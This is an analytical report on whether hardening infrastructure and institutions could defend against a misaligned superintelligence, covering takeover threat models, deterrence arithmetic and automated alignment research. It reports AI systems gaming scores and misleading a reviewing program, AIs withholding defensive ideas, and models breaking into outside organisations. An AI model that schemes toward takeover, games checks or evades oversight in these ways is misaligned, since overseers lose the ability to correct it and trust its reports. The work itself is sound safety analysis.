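Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, expect a superintelligence to find that eleventh route. They make the argument in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that compulsory DNA screening and a huge computer security effort would make the world a little safer, but they doubt that people would do either thoroughly. A laboratory somewhere might make suspicious DNA if paid enough, and when they wrote, American regulators were still struggling to close holes in the phone network that let foreign spies listen to officials' calls.

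Even if people did both jobs perfectly, Yudkowsky and Soares think a rogue superintelligence would find another way. It might start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory where it could make its own DNA. They think it would most likely use a method that nobody today can anticipate.

They also argue that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good is one through which it can do harm. This is convincing for an AI that runs factories or advises ministers, but less so for an AI with a narrow channel. An AI that can only submit proofs for checking can still provide verified software, and it has very little room to do anything else. But most of what AI companies want to sell needs a wider channel.

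Aharon Azulay suggests a more hopeful comparison. He says he could beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, if it started without its queen. He wonders whether safeguards could similarly give people enough of an advantage to beat a superintelligence. He had in mind tools for inspecting and monitoring models, but hardening could also provide such an advantage.

The extra pieces may be worth less than they seem. Programmers have trained a version of another chess engine, Leela, to play without its queen, and it beats many strong club players in fast games. Chess also has fixed rules, so a player with an extra queen can see every move the program is allowed to make. Yudkowsky and Soares think people have no complete list of what a superintelligence could do.

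Defenders can't rule out that a smarter AI will find a route of attack they haven't thought of. This is a weaker argument against defences when the AI is only moderately smarter than they are, because it has to discover the route and will then probably need computers, money and materials to use it. For example, a secret robot laboratory needs deliveries and electricity, which defenders could notice even if they had never imagined the laboratory.

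### Would people trust AIs to defend them?

People might use friendly AIs to stop hostile ones. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that this would fail in many scenarios, even if the friendly AIs were powerful. Attack may be easier than defence, the friendly AIs may lack resources, or people may not trust them enough to let them act. They may also have to stop others from building dangerous AIs, which goes well beyond guarding a network.

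It is difficult to trust an AI defender. Suppose an AI guarding a country's networks finds a rogue copy of another model in a foreign data centre and asks for permission to break in and delete it. Officials can't check its evidence in time, and a misaligned AI would make much the same request. The rogue copy may spread if they refuse, but if they always agree, their own AI can attack foreign computers whenever it claims to have found such a copy.

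Other countries may also fear the defender. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that even an aligned AI could transform the world in ways that many people reject, and give an enormous advantage to the values it was built with. Some states, perhaps with nuclear weapons, might take extreme measures to stop it.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three remedies that might work:

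- Someone forcibly prevents anyone from building AGI.
- Friendly AIs defend the world without letting people correct them or shut them down.
- After an AGI has caused a catastrophe, people build an enormous defence system against all AGIs.

He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of them because safe and powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use it aggressively, and small mistakes could be disastrous.

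The second remedy would also defeat the purpose of hardening, since people could no longer fix a mistake in the defending AI's aims. The third depends on a catastrophe that is bad enough to change minds but leaves people able to act.

Byrnes's argument applies mainly to AIs that act as guards, and much less to defences that don't require anyone to trust an AI's judgement, such as air filters or programs that engineers have proved correct. But those defences can't hunt down a rogue AI that is already loose. AIs built for that purpose might, though Vermeer considers them speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too.

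### Can weaker AIs build defences against stronger ones?

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that weak AIs could find and patch many superficial faults in the world's computers but would leave the deeper problems. An AI able to overhaul the internet so thoroughly that a superintelligence couldn't find a gap would almost surely be dangerous itself. People would therefore need to trust such an AI before they had the defences meant to make that trust unnecessary. Some critics whom Carlsmith quotes call this an ordering error, because people would have to solve alignment before they could safely use AIs to help with it.

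Carlsmith proposes working in stages, with each generation of AIs strengthening the defences enough to make the next generation safe to use. No single AI has to secure the whole internet. Carlsmith credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the point that many separate improvements can greatly reduce the danger even if none is decisive. For example, one team could use an AI to rewrite a web browser while another uses a different AI to design a better vaccine factory.

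How far this process can go depends on how much each stage adds. On the invented scale where an AI needs a capability of 50 to take over today's world, suppose developers use only AIs at least 5 points below this threshold. An AI at 45 builds defences that raise the threshold by 8 points to 58, so developers can then use an AI at 53. If every stage adds 8 points, the process can continue indefinitely. But if each stage adds half as much as the one before, the total gain (8 + 4 + 2 + …) stays below 16 however many stages there are. The threshold therefore stays below 66, and an AI at 70 could defeat all the defences.

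Returns will probably diminish in some areas. Once AIs have fixed the software, the remaining weaknesses will include old equipment, careless staff and routes nobody knows about. A slightly cleverer AI may not help much with those. Developers would have to notice that the threshold had stopped rising and halt AI development below it, or start relying on the AIs' motives.

The staged plan still answers the dilemma for moderately superintelligent AI. At the start, the defences only have to withstand the next system that developers build, not every possible superintelligence. AIs somewhat weaker than that system can help prepare the defences, but those AIs would have to honestly report the faults they find.

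### If attackers improve, won't defenders improve too?

Buterin objected to *AI 2027* by arguing that defenders would have new technology too. He applied this argument to disease, software and persuasion.

Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling infected people at once could cut it another threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1. But Buterin puts the combined cut at anywhere from 10-fold to 20-fold, and after a 10-fold cut each person with measles would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others. All these figures assume that nearly everyone uses the measures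 and that their effects multiply in full. Buterin also admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

For software, Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many faults at first, but he argues that once everyone had such a tool, developers would run it on their code before release. He cites a falling trend in faults per thousand lines of code, which is weak evidence because it comes from a survey he had an AI compile. His better argument draws on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which 100 million superintelligent copies think 2,400 times as fast as people. If they can't produce code without critical faults, he says, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario describes.

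To defend against persuasion, he wants each person to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what they see. He thinks it would be very hard to get everyone to adopt one in a short time. It would help a good deal if politicians, civil servants and key programmers had such tools, and many already consult several AIs before making decisions.

#### Whose AIs would the defenders use?

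Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the 100 million copies would be working for the attacker. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky questioned the belief that defensive AI will naturally stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of psychosis caused by AI, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared.

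Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and any new defensive technology would have to come from them. If a technology threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, thought it would be risky for AIs to hold back good ideas for defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He said outside experts could easily name reforms that would limit OpenAI's power and that OpenAI isn't pursuing, but people don't treat this as proof of bad intent. A misaligned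 AI could make a show of supporting many harmless projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

Davidson's test would work best on narrow tasks whose answers people can check, such as finding known faults in a program. It would reveal much less when an AI advised on which research to fund, because even honest experts disagree about that.

They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because it might think of a strategy they hadn't considered or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that. Davidson replied that building new physical infrastructure takes years, so six months might not matter much. Who is right depends on whether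 an attack is limited by cleverness or by factories and materials.

Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the sudden extermination in *AI 2027*, but he still thought that a misaligned superintelligence trusted by its company and the American government would have the advantage. Surviving the first strike would not be enough, because a country with an electricity grid that no AI can hack could still lose to a much larger army of robots.

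*More thoughts on the human-AGI war* argues that people can act before any hostile AI exists to respond. This advantage doesn't depend on how clever they are. A government can install manual switches or secure its power stations while its most capable opponents are still human, so defences built early are worth more than the same defences built during a crisis.

### Could poor odds put an AI off?

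Defences might work without being certain to hold. Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already has a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. The reasoning can be written simply. Give a successful takeover a value of 1 to the AI and a failed attempt a value of 0, and let *b* be the value of continuing to behave. If *p* is its chance of success, the AI does better by attacking only if

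*p* > *b*.

An AI that expects to get 30 per cent of what it wants by behaving would attack if it had a 50 per cent chance of success. Hardening that lowered this chance to 20 per cent would deter it, even though the defences would still fail one time in five if it attacked.

An AI that expects its developers to delete it has a *b* close to zero, so even a 1 per cent chance of success may be worth taking. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* mentions other ways deterrence could fail. The AI might be mistaken or overconfident about its chances, or it might want something short of global takeover and do great harm to get it. Developers could deter some AIs by raising *b*, for instance by promising to store a model's parameters instead of deleting them, as long as the AI believed the promise.

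Carlsmith adds that the number of routes to takeover matters as well as the odds of success. An AI might be willing to lie, for example, but not to kill. If it has many routes, at least one may require nothing it refuses to do. If defenders close the nonviolent routes, the AI may give up even though violent ones remain open. Higher odds of success also make an attempt worthwhile for an AI with only mild ambitions. Imperfect hardening could therefore stop a half-hearted AI that would have taken an easy opportunity.

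### How much smarter, and how many?

Defences are most likely to hold against a single AI that is only moderately smarter than people. It would still need physical things, it would sometimes misjudge its chances, and it couldn't be sure of persuading several trained people in a row. Weaker AIs could also help people prepare for it. RAND's hypothesis seems plausible in this range, though it was meant to cover superintelligence in general. Buterin's argument that defenders also improve has some force here, as long as defenders have AIs they can trust.

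A one-time pad would keep its secret even against a vastly superior AI, but most of the things people need to protect have no security proof like Shannon's. Carlsmith notes that restricting an AI with superhuman strategies would require superhuman oversight, which brings back Byrnes's problem of trust. Deterrence also fails if the AI has good reason to expect to win. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about an opponent like this, because the defences would have to be complete and people would have no way to check that they were.

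Even moderately superior AIs could overcome human defences if there were enough of them, as Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues. Large numbers of AIs might also remove the independence that layered defences depend on, if the AI running one barrier agrees to let another AI through.

The misaligned AIs might turn on each other instead. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, expected several misaligned superintelligences to be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains, but a different commenter wondered whether one of them might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning together and shared the gains equally, each could expect 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3 of the total. If humans offered one of them 80 per cent to change sides, it would do better to accept if it thought it had more than a 37.5 per cent chance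 of receiving that share (0.3 ÷ 0.8).

Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer so much, and Thane Ruthenis argued that they couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or verify that it was keeping its side. If it gave them tools for checking, they couldn't tell whether it had rigged the tools. This objection is strong when the AI is far beyond human understanding, but weaker when the AI can offer something people can check for themselves, such as the address of a data centre where another AI has hidden a copy of itself.

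## Who would build the defences, and could they be ready in time?

AI companies release stronger models every few months, while hospitals, water companies and parliaments plan over years. A defence does little good if it arrives after the AI it was meant to stop, so someone has to fund the slow work and start it early.

### Turning a warning into a defence

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways a society could adapt to AI into avoidance, defence and remedy, as does *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

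They apply this to a gradual loss of control. Companies, ministries and armies find that AIs decide faster or more cheaply than people, so they hand over more decisions, without intending any harm. The harm begins when AIs make important decisions on a large scale and no person can check them properly. If those AIs have bad aims, the result could be catastrophic.

To avoid this, a government could ban automated decisions in certain jobs until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as it requires trials of new drugs. As a defence, it could require a person to approve the most serious decisions, have auditors examine them before anyone acts, and protect staff who report problems. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI from its role, much as competition authorities overrule companies. The agency would have to be able to make that judgement without the AI's advice.

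Somebody has to notice the problem before any of this can happen. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society assesses a risk, compares possible responses, carries out the best ones, and measures whether they work, which informs the next assessment. Suppose officials learn that hospitals are letting AI decide who gets an intensive care bed. They might compare banning the practice with requiring a doctor to approve each decision, try both in a few hospitals, and adopt the one that works better. If they chose doctor approval, they would check a year later whether doctors were actually reviewing the cases before approving the decisions.

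Each turn of the cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to be harder to respond to, because it often contributes to harm indirectly and because some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it early.

### How long is the adaptation window?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the adaptation window (the time before a leading laboratory's new capability becomes widely available) an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. Keeping such an ability scarce forever would require increasingly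 intrusive controls, but defenders can anticipate its spread and prepare.

Toner sees two ways to gain time. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can forecast it more clearly, so that defenders start before it exists. If *F* is the useful warning before the capability appears, *L* is the lag before it spreads, and *D* is the time needed to build a defence, the defence is ready if

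*D* ≤ *F* + *L*.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. One of its earlier estimates was three months. The lag varies by task, with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reporting about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

The true lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Private tests can exaggerate the lag, though, if the testers use hosting companies that run the open models badly.

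This lag helps against criminals who have to wait for a published model, but not against a rogue AI that is itself the leading developer's newest system. In that case *L* is zero, and defenders have only as much time to prepare as they gain by forecasting the threat. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover AI takeover, and is less hopeful that adaptation would work there, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

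### What could people finish in four months?

The times below come from real defences. The last row assumes that owners replace industrial control equipment when it wears out, usually after 10 to 15 years according to NIST's guide to securing such equipment.

| Defence | Time taken | Possible in four months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a fault that attackers already exploit | Typically 3 months | Usually |
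| Developing the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days | No, though CEPI's target is 100 days |
| Bringing the November 2026 American DNA rules fully into effect | About 11 months | No |
| Taking the EU's AI Act from proposal to entry into force | Over 3 years | No |
| Getting a new large transformer | 2 to 4 years | No |
| Replacing industrial control equipment | 10 to 15 years | Only 2 or 3 per cent of it |

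Emergency work can be done in the time available. Engineers can install patches, cut remote access to old equipment and change passwords. Cloud companies can check customers more strictly, and governments can hand out respirators they have already bought. But even patching can take too long when there are many new faults, as the backlog from Project Glasswing shows.

Vaccines are a special case because scientists can't begin designing one for a new pathogen until they have its genome. Defenders would therefore have to use the window, and preferably the years before it, to build factories and agree on how to run the trials.

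Most of the other slow defences also have to start years ahead, based on a forecast, but the forecast doesn't need to be very precise. An engineer can fit a manual switch to a water pump without knowing which model will attack it, or in which year. A parliament can also pass a law early, with duties that begin once an independent test finds a particular capability. In an emergency, it would then need to agree only on the test result rather than the whole law.

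People don't always act on a clear forecast. In 2025 Toner thought that AI companies' own tests already gave society enough warning to start preparing for models that could help beginners make known pathogens. The new American rules on DNA orders will take full effect more than two years after that warning, and will bind only federally funded researchers. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit to beginners, so Toner's warning may have come a little early, but defences that take years to build need early warnings.

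### Who is paying, and how much?

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has made the largest promise. Its 26 per cent stake in the company was worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for AI resilience and health, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes, and at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to spend $25 billion.

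Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, divides it into biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the biological and cyber work is hardening as this report uses the term. When Zaremba set out the plan in 2026, the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

The foundation had spent much less before. It gave out about $7.6 million in 2024, and a separate scheme gave $40.5 million in 2025 to 208 non-profit organisations, most of which had nothing to do with hardening. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's value, so it would probably have less to give if people slowed AI down.

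OpenAI itself committed a further $1 billion in September 2026 to protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the commitment will consist of AI tools, training and technical help, starting in the United States. A billion dollars' worth of its own products may cost OpenAI far less than $1 billion in cash. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced an equivalent programme for biological defence, which gives vetted developers and American government partners access to a specialised model.

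Government programmes are smaller. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered nearly $30 million in prizes. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AIs safe rather than hardening. The project had over £27 million by February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Its grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million.

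Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, argues that resilience is neglected and that most money for AI risk goes to preventing the release of unsafe systems. It gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the American government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

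All of this funding is tiny compared with spending on AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The foundation's $1 billion for a year would cover about 12 hours of that spending, and its $130 million in resilience grants would cover about an hour and a half.

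This comparison exaggerates the neglect somewhat. Not all of the $725 billion is for AI, and ordinary budgets pay for a lot of hardening. The research firm Gartner estimates that the world spends over $200 billion a year on computer security, but most of that protects the organisations that can afford it, and the buyers are mainly guarding against human criminals.

### Why too little may get built

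Suppose a water company could replace its old control equipment for $3 million, and that this would lower the chance of a disastrous attack by two percentage points over the equipment's life. An attack would cost the company $50 million and the city around it another $450 million.

| Who counts the loss | Loss from an attack | Expected saving | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $50 million | $1 million | No |
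| The company and the city | $500 million | $10 million | Yes |

A sensible manager would keep the old equipment, even though replacing it would leave the company and city together $7 million better off. The gap between the company's benefit and everyone's benefit is wider for an AI takeover, since preventing one benefits everybody alive and people not yet born. A company's defences also sometimes only move the problem elsewhere, because a rogue AI that needs a few thousand computers will take them from whoever guards theirs worst.

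Poorer countries may be left behind. They can copy a software fix almost for free, but they can't get electrical engineers, hospital beds or a competent regulator that way. People could use a published model against a country that hadn't had the chance to prepare, so strong defences in America wouldn't make the model safe to release. The gap also endangers rich countries, because an AI that couldn't get into their data centres might set up somewhere with fewer checks.

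Politics makes underinvestment worse. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that resilience needs legislators, several agencies and many local bodies to work together, which the American government does badly. Restricting AI companies is more tempting because the president can often do it alone and the cost falls on the firms that create the risk.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) is more hopeful about the incentives. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, expects AI accidents to become common and argues that firms and countries that handle them well will gain an advantage. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI first, gains 100 a year from it, and loses 40 a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later but loses only 10 a year. Six years after the first country started, both will have a net gain of 360, and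 the second will then move ahead.

Jackson argues that companies have a selfish reason to prepare for frequent, moderate accidents, because a prepared company can overtake careless rivals after one. That reason doesn't apply to a single fatal takeover, after which nobody could overtake anyone. Preparing for ordinary accidents would still produce some of the backups and trained staff needed to defend against a takeover.

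### Grants, liability and minimum standards

Governments could close the water company's gap in several ways. A grant of a little over $2 million would make the new equipment worth buying. A minimum standard would require it. However, somebody would have to inspect the work, and the company would pass the cost on to its customers.

Liability would make the company pay for the city's losses as well as its own. That would raise its expected saving from replacing the old equipment to $10 million, but only if it could pay. A company worth $80 million can't lose more than that, so its expected saving would be $1.6 million and it would still keep the old equipment. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have to cover the rest and would charge more for badly protected systems. After a takeover there might be no courts to award damages, so liability can discourage carelessness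 only where it also causes smaller losses.

Experts doubt that strict rules are coming, at least for AI developers. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report a RAND survey of 24 US-based experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The survey used the Delphi method, so the experts answered over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most of the measures as the rounds went on.

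| More promising | Less promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government restrictions on particular actors |

The experts also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest starting with measures that don't need it, such as well-designed disclosure schemes. They also recommend legal protection for researchers who look for faults.

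These findings are a problem for hardening because the experts saw more promise in voluntary standards, and the owner of a weak system has little reason to follow one that costs more than it saves. But the survey covered incentives for AI developers, not water companies, and was done in early 2025, well before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The American DNA rules also show that a government can impose duties without a new law by attaching conditions to its grants.

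### Should hardening come first?

Kapoor and Narayanan would put resilience ahead of nonproliferation. They object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it. Nuclear controls rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control open-weight models, then access to other models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences spread across society, which don't all fail together. They don't oppose every restriction, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

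Their case is strong for misuse by criminals, who will sooner or later get hold of capable models, but weaker for takeover. Only a few companies can build the most capable system in the world, so if the danger comes from that system, controlling those companies is more practical than controlling everyone with a good computer. Toner similarly thinks limits on chip exports are far more realistic for the largest computing clusters than for a few chips in someone's basement.

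In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry most about war between states. If governments believe that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the rest, they may race recklessly or attack a rival that seems about to win. The RAND strategy draws on the Cold War, when nuclear-armed submarines that could survive a surprise attack gave each side less reason to strike first. Their plan, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, is for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a while would not be a disaster.

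A country that feels safe in second place can take the time to test its models properly, which would also help with alignment. But a strategy for surviving a rival's AI doesn't necessarily protect a country from its own, and stronger military AI could be useful to a rogue system that took control of it.

David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, disagrees with prioritising resilience. He expects AI to surpass people across the board in about five years, and thinks that human extinction could be more likely than not unless people change course. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because all other resilience would be meaningless after extinction. He says other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

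Some preparation could make extinction less likely, so it can be worthwhile even though extinction would make every other kind pointless. Suppose the risk of a fatal takeover is 60 per cent, good hardening would lower it to 50, and a ban would lower it to 10. If people could pursue only one, campaigning for the ban would be the better choice as long as it had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If they could pursue both, and the campaign had a 15 per cent chance, the overall risk would be 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 50, or 44 per cent, which is lower than either would achieve alone.

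So the disagreement is largely about how likely a ban is and how much hardening would help without one. Someone who shares Krueger's view of the danger but thinks a ban has almost no chance should want a lot of hardening, while someone who expects a superintelligence to overcome any defence should put nearly all their effort into getting a ban.

### Can anyone measure a society's readiness?

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for judging how well a country could cope with AI risks. The indicators cover the country's vulnerability, its ability to respond to a shock, and its longer-term efforts to adapt. For cyber attacks, they might include how much the country relies on digital services, how quickly people install patches, and how many security specialists it is training. For biological attacks, they might include hospital capacity,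 stocks of medicines and the screening of DNA orders.

Gandhi and colleagues did an exploratory test of the framework on Australia, using public data. They concluded that the country might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, screening of orders for biological and chemical materials, and better security practices in government. They didn't try to score Australia, and they found it hard to judge whether the country was prepared enough because they had no agreed level of readiness to compare it with. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show how a country compares with others but not whether it is safe. The biological data were fairly detailed, but the researchers found no cybersecurity index with useful figures for its separate parts.

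A good score may also overstate how well prepared a country is. The Global Health Security Index, one of the trial's sources, ranked the United States and Britain first and second in the world in 2019, but COVID-19 then killed a great many people in both. The trial covered cyber, chemical and biological attacks but not an AI acting on its own, so it would not have measured how quickly Australia could find and shut down a rogue copy of a model. Timed drills could measure response times directly. An electricity company can time how long its staff take to restore power by hand, and a cloud company can time how long it takes to find a test program hidden on its machines.

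## Would hardening buy time for alignment research?

Hardening doesn't stop anyone from training a stronger AI. If a developer will have an AI next spring that could take over today's world, protecting power stations won't delay it. At best, the defences will raise the capability needed for a takeover enough that people survive that AI.

So when supporters say that hardening buys time, they can only mean time to study AIs that have passed the old threshold but not the new one. Extra time before such AIs exist has to come from slower development. A month spent studying these AIs may be more useful than a month of research today. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith expects that AIs capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If he is right, researchers would have much better assistants during that month.

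Study time starts only once the defences are working. If builders finish them three months after the first AI passes the old threshold, people are unprotected for those three months and researchers lose that time.

### How long would the study time last?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months.

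Suppose defences raise the takeover threshold by two doublings, so that an AI has to handle tasks four times as long before it can take over. Let *k* be the number of doublings, *d* the time each one takes, and *s* the factor by which AI-driven research speeds up progress. The study time is then

*T* = *k* × *d* ÷ *s*.

In one cycle of alignment research, a team might find a fault, work out its cause, change the training and test the result. The last column is based on an assumed cycle length of two months.

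| Pace of AI progress | Study time | Research cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every four months | 8 months | 4 |
| One doubling every 89 days | About 6 months | About 3 |
| One every four months, sped up tenfold | About 24 days | None |

Nobody has measured how far any defence raises the threshold, so the two doublings are only an illustration. Air filters might add almost nothing against an AI that plans to blackmail ministers. Task length is also a crude guide to whether an AI could take over, because that depends on its access and on how many copies are running.

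A defence can also lose value after it is built. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so the encryption still works. But a later model might improve the attack, and defenders who had relied on that encryption would then have less time for alignment research than they expected.

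The last row of the table may be too pessimistic, because AIs that speed up capabilities research could speed up alignment research as well. If both became ten times faster, a research cycle would take six days, and 24 days would again be enough for four. But some steps are hard to speed up. Suppose a team spends 50 days of its two-month cycle thinking and programming, then ten days waiting for a training run. If AI makes only the thinking and programming ten times faster, the cycle takes 15 days, and the team can complete just one in 24 days. Carlsmith similarly worries that if ordinary pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) produced scheming AIs, researchers would have to repeat that stage in different ways, which would take a great deal of computing.

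### Can AIs do the research?

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether AIs could help alignment research keep up with the models. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much broader trial in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had tests, such as deception, flattery, power seeking and leaking private information, and set five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each.

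Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. It then saw its score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The copies could read one another's results but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept another test for each behaviour entirely hidden, to catch methods that only taught a model to do well on the known tests.

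For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden test. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the tests the AIs were working on.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The AIs' best method beat the best human one in all seven, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not see a score and revise their ideas, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Perhaps more important, the AI cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150, so a company could afford to try far more ideas than with people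 alone.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether weaker AIs can help align stronger ones, as hardening's supporters need them to. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best result closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, at 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. The experiment is therefore little evidence about what would happen if the weaker model were much less capable than the stronger one.

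#### What the trial leaves out

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their check for side effects was also loose, because a method failed only if it lowered instruction-following scores by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the small models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

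Chen and colleagues confirmed that the AIs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these AIs had rerun the same method to try for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They caution that their AIs weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

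The biggest limitation is that researchers already knew about all ten behaviours and could measure them in models far too weak to take over. Study time is most valuable for faults that first appear in stronger AIs. No test would exist for such a fault when it appeared, so the automated researchers would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may show up only when an AI works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. They fear that alignment would improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In that case, AI help would shorten the study time more than the research cycle.

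After its models recently broke into outside organisations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't complete within the rules. Before it added these tests, an automated researcher could have raised a model's audit score without correcting the misalignment.

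Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a metric. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers argue about what an experiment means and then run another. He is fairly optimistic about automating both. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as deciding whether a whole safety plan makes sense, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree. He hopes automated experiments will produce better tools for checking conceptual work. The August trial is good evidence that the first kind of research can be automated, but it provides little evidence about the other two.

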